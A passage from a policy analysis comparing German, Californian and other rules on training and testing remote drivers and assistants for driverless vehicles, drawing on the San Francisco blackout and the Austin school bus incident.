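Bitkom also objects to the rule that only an individual can be a technical supervisor. It wants companies to be able to hold the role and divide the duties among their staff. Someone who talks to passengers, for instance, would not need the same qualifications as someone who approves manoeuvres. The proposal would move Germany towards the company-based approach of the US drone plans, and Bitkom names Britain's planned operator licence as a model.

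Dividing the work this way could improve training, because the company could match each test to a task, but it could also weaken the rules if the company took over the legal role and nobody specified which tests its staff had to pass. Maintenance staff must now have a master craftsman's certificate or an engineering qualification. Bitkom proposes requiring relevant vocational training and a pass in the manufacturer's course instead. It makes no comparable proposal for a practical test of supervisors. Extending the helpers' yearly test to everyone who approves manoeuvres would address Bitkom's complaint about irrelevant degrees better than just removing the degree requirement.

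The association had further requests:

- It wanted companies to be able to test vehicles without a supervisor on site.
- It asked for clarification that a brief loss of connection does not break the rule that supervisors can act "at all times".
- It wanted to drop the fixed 90-day vehicle test, because the vehicles monitor themselves continuously.

Parliament amended the ordinance a few months later but did not change the supervisor's qualifications. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the amending act on 26 March 2026 after rewriting the article of the government's draft that dealt with the ordinance. The final wording, in the paper *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) from the Bundesrat, the upper house, changes only section 16 of the ordinance, on testing permits.

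The May 2026 amendment allows the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the vehicles, to also exempt test vehicles from the general vehicle regulations. Bitkom, an industry association, had supported this change so that companies would not have to apply to several offices. But the amendment kept the on-site supervisor for tests, the 90-day test and the rule that a technical supervisor must be a human being. Section 14 still requires the engineering qualification and still includes no refresher training for the technical supervisor.

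### Remote drivers under the 2025 ordinance

Like California, Germany has separate rules for people who drive remotely and people who only assist. The federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published the remote-driving ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (StVFernLV), in July 2025. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of 30 November 2030.

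A remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver whenever they control it or are required to. Under section 10, they must be at least 21 and be employed by the vehicle's keeper. They must have held a licence for the vehicle's class, issued in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, continuously for at least three years. They need no engineering qualification. They must meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers, have adequate hearing, and be able to make out the relevant information on the screen. They may have no more than three penalty points.

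The keeper trains the drivers. The ordinance lists 11 subjects, including how to take over and hand back control, how to compensate for delay in the video link, simulator-type sickness, workload, and driving in the traffic and weather that the driver will meet. It sets no minimum hours and requires no final examination. Under the ordinance, the course serves to demonstrate safe driving, but a person qualifies if they have taken part ("teilgenommen hat").

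Delay is a good example of a skill that a driver could lose without noticing. The ordinance normally allows a total of 0.2 seconds for the picture to reach the driver and the command to reach the vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.78 metres in that time. If the delay grows to 0.25 seconds, the system must calculate the speed at which the vehicle would again cover only 2.78 metres:

50 km/h × 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 40 km/h

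The screen shows the new speed and a signal warns the driver, who must slow down without endangering the vehicles behind. On a good network, a driver might not have to do this for months.

Under Section 11, which covers keeping up such skills, the keeper must regularly ("regelmäßig") check the driver's "Handlungssicherheit" (roughly, the ability to act safely and surely). The keeper can ride along, record or otherwise monitor real drives, or use test drives in a simulator. The keeper must also give further training after technical or operational changes. A driver whose ability is lacking may not work.

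This is stricter than the rule for technical supervisors because checks continue after qualification, changes to the system trigger training, and poor performance takes the driver off duty. However, the ordinance doesn't specify how often "regularly" is, so a company could say it complied whether it checked each driver every month or every two years. It also doesn't specify what the check must contain or who should mark it, so a recording of an easy drive between two depots might be enough.

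The German ordinance also sets no minimum amount of remote driving. The law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes how a remote driver might watch several automated vans and take over for a few seconds when one is unsure how to pass roadworks. CMS considers this legal because the ordinance forbids driving two vehicles at once but doesn't forbid watching several. A person who took over ten times a month for 30 seconds each time would drive remotely for one hour a year.

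| | Technical supervisor | Supervisor's helper | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Engineering degree or technician's qualification | Three years' work in transport or the motor trade | At least 21, with three years holding a licence |
| Driving licence for the vehicle's class | Always | If they drive or approve manoeuvres | Always |
| Who trains them | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Keeper |
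| Repeated training | None prescribed | At least yearly | After technical or operational changes |
| Repeated test | None prescribed | Practical test with each course | "Regular" checks, no interval set |
| Minimum recent practice | None | None | None |

The authority that approves the operating area gets proof of each named driver's employment and training, and can ask for the training records. It must withdraw the approval if the keeper uses someone who doesn't meet the requirements. The ordinance doesn't require the keeper to submit the results of the regular checks, so the authority may not learn how often they take place.

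The five-year limit may produce better evidence. Every vehicle keeper must commission an independent research project on how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote driver, and on whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. The project must produce annual interim reports and a final report within 36 months of the vehicle's registration. The final report for a vehicle registered in January 2026 would be due by January 2029, in time to influence a successor rule, but final reports for vehicles registered after November 2027 would not be due until after the ordinance had expired.

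Section 4 doesn't require these projects to measure how quickly drivers lose skills, though they easily could. If companies recorded the date and result of every check, and how much each driver had driven since the last one, researchers could compare drivers checked at different intervals.

### What study M359 recommended

The Federal Highway Research Institute, which advises the transport ministry, commissioned researchers at a traffic research institute in Würzburg to study what a remote driver should be able to do. *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation* (Maag, Gary and Neukum, 2025), study M359 in the Federal Highway Research Institute's series, covers only remote driving, not remote assistance.

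The researchers first searched the scientific literature and found hardly anything on the fitness or training of remote drivers. The papers mostly covered delay, awareness of the surroundings and the difficulty of taking over a vehicle. The researchers then looked at remote operation in rail, shipping and aviation, but judged that little of it applied to road traffic because those environments are so different. They also compared the legal requirements for other kinds of drivers, held structured interviews with 19 experts and discussed their results with specialists at a workshop.

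In their account, a remote driver should handle the vehicle as well as a driver sitting in it, for example in keeping to the lane and choosing a suitable speed. This is harder to do remotely because the screen is flat, the driver does not feel the vehicle accelerate or brake, and the picture arrives late, which can also cause nausea. Remote drivers may also take the consequences less seriously because they are in no danger themselves. They must also talk with passengers, colleagues and people at the scene.

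Maag and colleagues also saw one advantage, because a company can select, train and check its remote drivers and so could hold them to a higher standard than most drivers meet.

Many of the study's recommendations closely match the ordinance, including the minimum age of 21, the limit of three penalty points and the methods for regular checks. The institute published the study in September 2025, two months after the ordinance appeared, but the similarity suggests that the ministry already knew the results.

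The ordinance is weaker than the study's recommendations in several respects. The researchers wanted three years of active driving experience, but the ordinance requires only three years of holding a licence. They recommended a theoretical and a practical examination at the end of training, with an examiner who had not taught the candidate, but the ordinance requires only that candidates take the keeper's own course. They also wanted regular further training and periods of driving a real vehicle from the driver's seat. The ordinance requires further training only after changes and does not require any driving from inside a vehicle.

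The study also proposed limiting the remote driver's licence to five years. To renew it, drivers would have to show that they were still physically and mentally fit and of good character, but they would not have to retake the driving examination. The ordinance creates no such personal licence.

Losing the independent examination matters more than losing the five-year licence. An examiner from outside the training team would have made each driver's first result more credible, and later checks could have used it as a baseline. A medical and character review every five years would detect failing eyesight, but the authority would learn little from it about the skills of a driver who had not practised an emergency stop since qualifying.

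The study recommends regular checks of driving ability, but it does not give an interval either. It relied on interviews, which can show which tasks experts consider difficult but not when drivers become unsafe at them. To find that out, researchers would have to retest the same people after different lengths of time. Maag and colleagues acknowledged that the available research made it almost impossible to derive rules on fitness and supervision.

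The suggestion to use recordings of everyday drives is promising for routine skills, since a computer could measure lane-keeping on every trip and detect a gradual decline without a scheduled test. The simulator would still have to cover rare events, because a driver who has had no connection failure this year will have no recording of one.

### France, Britain and Japan

In France, anyone who intervenes remotely in an automated transport service must have a driving licence for the vehicle's class and an authorisation for the task, called an *habilitation*. The company that runs the service probably issues the *habilitation*, as French tram operators do for their own drivers. The 2021 ordinance behind the scheme sets no renewal interval and leaves the detailed conditions to implementing rules.

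Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing organisations, called "no-user-in-charge operators", that will be responsible for vehicles travelling without anyone on board who could be asked to drive. The operator will have to make sure that its remote staff are competent, but the Act does not create a personal licence that those staff would have to renew. How long the operator's licence lasts depends on regulations under the Act. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

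Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The permit holder appoints a supervisor for automated operation, who may work remotely, and must train that person. The state does not examine or license the supervisor.

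## California's 2026 rules for remote drivers and remote assistants

California sets personal requirements for remote staff, as Germany does, but leaves their training and testing to the company, as Britain and Japan do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. Section 227.38 covers remote drivers and section 227.40 covers remote assistants. Under both, a company may give people only the types of work it has trained and certified them to do, but neither section requires the company to test them again after certifying them.

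Both sections are in Article 3.7, which covers testing. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a deployment permit under Article 3.8.

### Who may do each job

A remote driver needs a state permit under the California DMV rules. The driver must have held a valid driving licence for the three years before the application, with any endorsements that the vehicle requires. They may have no more than one violation point on their record, and must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone. They must also have had no conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years. As in Germany, the three-year rule sets how long the person must have held a licence, but not how much they must have driven.

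The company must enrol each remote driver in a state programme that alerts employers when an employee's driving record changes. The DMV therefore continuously monitors remote drivers' conduct on the road, but not their skill at driving remotely. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers, including knowledge and skills tests, but those tests concern driving from the cab.

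Besides training and certification, a remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and a working relationship with the company. A newly licensed driver could qualify, as could someone who regained their licence after a drink-driving ban.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle, held for three years | Valid |
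| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Company certification | For each type of task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe its assessment | No requirement |
| Retraining interval | None set | None set |
| Minimum recent practice | None | None |
| State-run test of remote work | None | None |

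### Certification for each type of request

A new assistant first takes a foundation course on the driving system, the tools, and the procedure for passing a problem to someone more senior. The company assesses what they have learned, trains them for a particular type of request, and can then certify them for it. Once they are certified, the company may assign them requests of that type. Remote drivers go through the same steps for each type of driving task.

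This addresses a weakness of general qualifications. If a company treated stopped school buses as a separate type, a question like the one from the Austin car could go only to people who had trained for it. But the rules let the company decide what counts as a type. It could put every question about identifying objects into one type, and an assistant who had practised with plastic bags and traffic cones would then be certified for school buses too.

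Companies also have a practical reason to certify widely. Suppose 12 assistants are on shift, three of them are certified for flooded roads, and each assistant is busy with another vehicle 40 per cent of the time. If their workloads are independent, there is a 6.4 per cent chance that none of the three is free when a car reaches a flooded road (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all 12 were certified, the chance that nobody was free would be about 1 in 60,000. In a real storm many cars would need help at once, which strengthens the case for certifying everyone, and the cheapest way to do that is to make the certificate easy to get.

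The rules do little to prevent this. The company's assessments must allow "sufficient evaluation of a person's readiness" for the specific type of work, which suggests some kind of practical exercise. But the only subjects listed for assessment are knowledge of the driving system, the tools and the escalation procedure, all of which a multiple-choice quiz could cover. The rules also don't set a pass mark.

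The same California DMV rules require test drivers who sit in the car to be trained in defensive driving, including practical experience of recovering from hazardous situations. Section 227.38 lists no such practice for remote drivers, although they have to recover from the same hazards with delayed video and no feel for the vehicle's movement.

### What happens after certification

If a remote assistant earns certificates for ten types of request in May 2026 and then takes a year's leave, the company may assign them requests of any of those types on their first day back. An airline captain or a reactor operator could not return to work so directly after a year away.

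The company must keep an up-to-date list of the types of work each person is certified to do. The list need not show when they earned each certificate, how well they did, or when they last did that type of work. If a mistake like the one in Austin happened in California, an inspector could use the list to check whether the assistant was certified, but not whether they had seen a stopped school bus in the past year. The US Army's readiness reports on its drone units had a similar gap.

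Changes to the equipment don't clearly trigger retraining either. Under both sections, companies are expected to update the tools that remote staff use. A company that makes a material change to its course must send the DMV the new outline within ten business days, but existing staff don't expressly have to take the new course. The DMV could argue that someone who learned on an old screen no longer has the required training in the current tools. That reading would be sensible, but a plain rule would give companies more reason to retrain staff. Germany, for example, requires further training for remote drivers after technical changes.

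A company must immediately remove anyone who no longer meets the eligibility requirements, and may reinstate them once it has verified that they meet them again. A suspended driving licence would clearly lead to removal, but a series of wrong answers would do so only if the company chose to withdraw the certificate.

California's DMV requires companies to review their plans for working with police, firefighters and ambulance crews at least once a year. It first proposed quarterly changes to the plans and the related training. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, asked for updates only when needed, and the DMV settled on the annual review, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV could have set a similar minimum for retraining remote staff.

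### Why assistants don't need a permit

The California DMV originally wanted to require permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which accompanied the April 2025 proposal, describes remote staff as critical to safe operation and the permit as a way to ensure that they are qualified and trained. The permit would also have helped police investigating an incident identify the person involved.

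Commenters replied that assistants neither drive the vehicle nor take over when its system fails, so they do not need a permit meant mainly to let the state oversee driving records. The California DMV agreed and added that assistants may join and leave companies often, which would make individual permits an unnecessary burden. Industry commenters also persuaded the DMV to align its definitions of both roles with SAE International's.

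The argument about driving records is fairly strong. The permit would not have involved a performance test, and a clean record would have been little evidence of whether an assistant could interpret a confusing camera picture. But the DMV could have kept a simple register of assistants, which would have let it contact them after an incident without relying on the company's list. The point about turnover also supports the opposite conclusion, because a company that often replaces its assistants has many who have just finished training, which gives outsiders more reason to want evidence that the training works.

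The department's broader defence is that it prefers to regulate results. It told Daimler Truck North America, which had asked for a performance-based system, that it had favoured "outcome-oriented standards rather than prescriptive mandates". The department can also now respond to bad results without suspending a company's permit. It can reduce the company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require a person on board, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing.

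Regulating results works only if the regulator can see them, and mistakes by remote assistants are hard to see. Companies must report when a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, but that rule doesn't cover a vehicle that an assistant wrongly sends past a school bus without it getting stuck. A police officer who saw the mistake could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must normally pass to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice includes the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and the place, but it need not include whether an assistant had answered a question or when that assistant last trained.

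### Fatigue

The fatigue requirement applies only to remote drivers. The company must describe how it assesses the risk of fatigue and how it will reduce or prevent fatigue and the errors it causes. The California DMV justified this by noting that remote drivers can perform the driving task themselves.

The description does not have to include a limit on hours. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, as the California Assembly paper points out. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in the state, by contrast, may not drive for more than 12 hours in any 24 without a continuous break of at least six hours.

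Leaving assistants out is harder to justify. Steering keeps a remote driver occupied, whereas an assistant may wait a long time and then have to interpret a strange scene immediately. The vigilance research Bainbridge cited suggests that an assistant's attention would decline well before the end of a shift. A fatigue assessment could check whether assistants' wrong answers cluster in the last hours of the night, using records the company probably already has.

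### Emergency calls within 30 seconds

Since 1 July 2026, a company has had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds on a dedicated telephone line. Officials near a robotaxi must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, and remote staff must be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. San Francisco's blackout in December 2025 showed why a deadline was needed, as one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes.

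The 2024 statute behind this rule requires whoever answers the telephone to have situational awareness of *all* autonomous vehicles on public roads, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Nobody could maintain that awareness for a fleet of thousands. The regulation more realistically refers to the vehicle in question.

The duty to answer calls by a deadline is the easiest in the rules to test, because a police dispatcher can time how long a company takes to pick up. That timing doesn't measure what the person who answers does next. The regulation uses the term "remote operations support personnel", which also covers customer support and dispatch staff. Sections 227.38 and 227.40 require no training for those staff unless they also drive or assist. A company could meet the deadline with a receptionist who then had to find an assistant, although the statute requires the person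 who answers to be able to stop the vehicle or have it moved.

Most remote assistants will rarely take a call from a firefighter whose hose is blocked by a robotaxi. A company could cheaply prepare them by having a trainer make unannounced practice calls. The DMV could also make unannounced calls and record how long the staff take to answer and how long they take to get the vehicle moving safely.

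### Training in the safety case

A company that tests or deploys driverless vehicles must describe its safety case to the DMV. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV definition applies to both Article 3.7 and Article 3.8, and requires a description of remote operations covering four subjects:

- what prompts a vehicle to ask for help, and how quickly staff respond
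- what the assistant sees, such as camera pictures and speed, and how this helps them understand the situation
- the average and maximum delay in the connection, and how the company tested that its operations can cope
- the training process for remote drivers or assistants

This makes training part of the review for commercial services as well as for tests. If a company's safety argument depends on assistants recognising school buses, for example, the DMV can ask how the company knows they still can. The department may also hire outside technical experts to review the safety case.

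Even so, the "training process" requirement is brief. The definition does not require companies to report how often people retrain, what share fail, or how long they remember what they learned. Companies also don't have to submit all their supporting evidence, because the department agreed that much of it would be too technical and bulky. A company could describe a thorough process without showing any results.

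The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies update their safety cases within ten business days of a material change. Commenters had complained that "material" was unclear and constant updates would be burdensome. Companies now provide the description when they apply for permits or when the department requests it. Testing permits last two years, so a company's whole approach to remote work might normally be reviewed every two years, though the company must report material changes to its courses sooner.

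The safety case must also explain how the company tests its incident response plans, for instance with simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. This is the closest the rules come to requiring recurrent practice. But a company could meet the requirement by running a drill with one shift, so some assistants might never take part.

### Foreign licences and the law that starts in 2028

The rules don't specify which country must issue a remote worker's driving licence. According to the California Assembly paper, the DMV confirmed to the committee that held the June hearing that a foreign licence counts as valid, so companies may place remote staff abroad.

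A foreign licence shows that someone can drive, but not that they know California's rules on school buses or carpool lanes. A Californian licence would be somewhat better evidence, although its holder may have taken the test 20 years ago. Remote drivers' records must also meet standards based on California's violation points, and it is not obvious how a company would apply those to offences recorded abroad.

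Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, partly closes this gap. From 1 July 2028, it requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence of the right class that is valid in California. This requirement does not cover remote assistants, so a company whose staff only assist could still employ them overseas.

In the law's findings, as published by GovBuddy, lawmakers declare that remote assistants and drivers must understand California traffic law, and that people who give vehicles "remote input" must be in the United States to reduce communication delays. Delay matters most for remote drivers, because they steer and brake in real time. A fraction of a second makes little difference to an assistant studying a stationary scene, which partly justifies treating the two roles differently. But knowledge of traffic law matters at least as much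 for assistants as for drivers, and the law doesn't require anyone to test that knowledge.

The wording on licences is not entirely clear either. Senator Dave Cortese's office described the requirement as a "U.S. driver's license" in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. But the enacted text requires only a licence valid for operation in California, and does not expressly exclude foreign licences.

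Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required assistants as well as drivers to be in the country and hold a Californian licence, according to a California Assembly summary. A version also called for at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. In a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), Cortese, who wrote the bill, complained that remote operators did not need a Californian licence and were responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time.

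The libertarian Reason Foundation called the licence requirement arbitrary in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It also objected that the staffing ratio did not reflect the large differences between driving and assisting, or how often vehicles need help. The objection to the ratio is a good one, and a fixed ratio could even have reduced assistants' practice. If a type of request arises once in every 1,000 vehicle-days, cutting the number of vehicles per assistant from 20 to three would lengthen the average gap between such requests for each assistant from 50 days to 333.

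Lawmakers dropped the ratio from the final law, which instead requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents for which vehicles or officials request their support. Companies must also have enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect. The law firm Holland & Knight wrote in *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (Legal 500, 2026) that the amendments had apparently met at least some of the industry's concerns.

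Senate Bill 1246 adds no training duty for remote drivers or assistants. Its training provisions are mainly for people who meet the vehicles on the street. The state's police training commission must create a voluntary course for officers, and must review and certify the instruction that companies give on overriding a vehicle's controls by hand. The law sets up no similar outside review of the courses that remote staff take. Its requirement for an immediate response may lead companies to certify more assistants for more types of request, because section 227.40 will still bar an uncertified assistant from answering, even if no one else is free.

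## Robotaxi remote staff in practice: workload, training and failures

California leaves companies to train and test their own remote staff, and until 2026 outsiders knew little about how they did it. On 3 February that year, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven developers of driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and Markey published their letters. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that remote staff advise the vehicle and never drive it, and most of the other companies gave the same answer.

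Some of these companies train their staff more thoroughly than any rule requires. But Waymo, which gave the most detail, had two well-documented failures that winter. Its cars blocked streets during a blackout in San Francisco, and one passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Better testing of individual agents might have prevented the school bus failure, but probably not the blocked streets.

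### How many people cover how many vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. Agents respond to requests rather than watching assigned cars. Each request goes to an available agent certified for it, who usually deals with it in seconds and then waits for the next. The figure of 43 is only a rough upper estimate, because some of the cars are parked or charging at any given moment and Waymo told Markey that its real ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential.

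Staffing 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 full-time people. If a type of request came up three times a day across the fleet and these people shared those requests equally, each would handle one about every 100 days.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them on local road rules. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

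Tesla's remote staff, who work in Austin and Palo Alto, can also drive the cars remotely. Tesla describes this in its letter as a last resort when nothing else has freed the car. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres a second, a mistake could still injure someone. Tesla did not disclose how often operators do this or how long their commands take to reach the car.

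Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specialist prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training, so specialists can keep the skill only through practice sessions, much as reactor operators do for a large pipe break.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's report on their replies. Waymo argued that the raw number would be of little use in judging its cars, because they resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, suspects that companies keep quiet because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reported.

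Whatever the motive, the missing figure matters for training because it determines how much practice staff get. Motional has disclosed a little about what its remote sessions involve. About 90 per cent involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but by 2026 about 6 per cent did. If Motional had tested an agent mainly on such obstacles in 2022, the test would have suited the job then but covered little of it by 2026.

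Companies were also reluctant to discuss mistakes. Waymo and May Mobility said that details of incidents involving remote assistance were confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Motional said remote assistance had played no part in any crash or near miss it had had.

### Initial training and later checks

The table summarises what the companies told Markey about training.

| Company | Before working alone | Afterwards |
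|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice and skill assessments | Performance measures and reviews of errors; no retest interval given |
| May Mobility | Course of several days, scored simulator tests, then supervised work with real vehicles | Managers observe live shifts; no retest interval given |
| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | "Regular and ongoing" training; no interval given |
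| Nuro | A structured qualification programme | Performance monitoring; no retest interval given |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases and a team leader's assessment | Random audits of requests; no retest interval given |
| Waymo | Lectures, simulations of recorded events, supervised live work and a test for each type of request | Recertification training every six months and monthly coaching |
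| Zoox | Training that it says meets California's rules | Regular tests and audits, with extra training after changes to tools or service areas; no interval given |

Only Waymo gave an interval for repeat training. Its agents retrain every six months, about as often as an airline captain returns to the simulator. California's rules set no interval. Waymo also enforces its certificates through software, so an agent's account opens only the tools the agent has qualified to use.

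Waymo says it decertifies agents immediately for mistakes and retrains them before they return. This is stricter than anything the other companies described, but it works only when Waymo notices the mistake. The company logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs, and team leaders use a sample of events in coaching. It also measures how quickly agents handle requests, which could encourage them to answer before they have looked properly.

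It is hard to tell how demanding the six-monthly recertification is, because Waymo's letter gives no pass mark, failure rate or list of scenes that agents must recognise. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spent several days at one of its sites and confirmed that Waymo followed the AVSC's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence that the training takes place as described, but Waymo has not published how often its agents answer correctly.

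When May Mobility's reviewers find a session that an agent could have handled better, the company turns it into a simulator exercise and coaches the agent individually. US nuclear plants must similarly revise their training after operators make mistakes.

Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Neither company published error rates by hour of the shift, so readers can't tell whether Aurora's longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

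### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Problems began when too many cars sent these requests at once.

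Waymo first treated the number of stopped cars as confidential. Its representative said only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

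Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars handled them well at first. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

That is nearly two stops per car. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The total may overstate how many cars were waiting for an agent, because Waymo said it may include cars held up by ordinary congestion.

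Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, so suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets.

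Passengers also struggled to get through to customer support. Transport Topics (2025) reported that one man stuck in a stationary car gave up after about three minutes and walked.

A test of one agent handling one request would not have detected this weakness. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute and reaches 200 after 20 minutes. A car that joins then waits five minutes, even though every agent is still answering correctly in 30 seconds.

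Training agents to work faster would help only a little. If it cut the time per request by a tenth, the team could answer about 44 requests a minute, and the queue would still grow. To stop that, the company would need more agents, fewer cars on the road or fewer questions from each car.

Waymo's main fixes were of this kind. It added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said it had also given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling urgent problems first. Waymo would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

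Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when they are too busy, can call in more people, transfer requests to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis. These are sensible ways to prevent a backlog, but a company also needs to know that they work when a whole city loses power.

Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). He thought regulators should require some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). He suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

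California's new reporting rules would cover only part of such an event. According to the California Assembly paper, when someone has to retrieve a vehicle or drive it away, the company must report how long it was stuck and whether others were stuck at the same time. More than 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops would not appear in the reports, however long the cars had waited for an answer.

### What investigators know about the Austin school bus

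The NTSB notice on the Austin case shows that a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and moved off only after that answer.

The board has published no findings about the agent's training. As of September 2026, it had not determined the probable cause of this incident or the similar ones it was investigating in Austin. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board is also examining an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

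If Waymo's six-month rule already applied in January, the agent had probably trained or recertified since the previous July. In that case, either the training did not cover this kind of scene well enough, or the agent had learned how to handle it and still made a mistake. A shorter interval between training sessions might not have helped with either problem.

In his report, Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work overseas. The median delay to Waymo's US centres is about 0.15 seconds, which would hardly matter when the car and the bus were both stopped. The board could settle both points by publishing the agent's licence status and the connection record.

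Poor remote advice may explain only a small share of the school bus violations. Schools recorded 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, but the board has so far documented a wrong remote answer in one case. If software caused most of the others, retraining agents would not prevent them.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and handle them better than human drivers, Education Week (2026) reported. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in January, which gives his comparison some support. That does not excuse the agent's error, because the agent was asked specifically about the bus's signals and answered incorrectly.

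### "Advice, not driving"

The companies' main defence is that a remote assistant only gives advice, which the vehicle can reject. Motional even objects to the term "remote assistance operator". Waymo cites a case where an agent suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe even if nobody answers a request for help.

The vehicle can check a suggested path against what its own sensors detect, and it can brake without human approval. These safeguards are a good answer to the fear that a remote worker could steer a car into someone.

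That answer is weaker for the Austin case, where the car had requested help because it was uncertain. Markey's report also cites the case as a reason to doubt that vehicles will ignore dangerous advice.

Aurora's safeguard covers cases where remote staff don't answer, but not cases where they give a wrong answer. Even a missing answer can do harm when many vehicles stop at once. In San Francisco, a car waiting at a dark junction may have kept its passengers safe while holding up an ambulance.

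### Which failures could an individual licence prevent?

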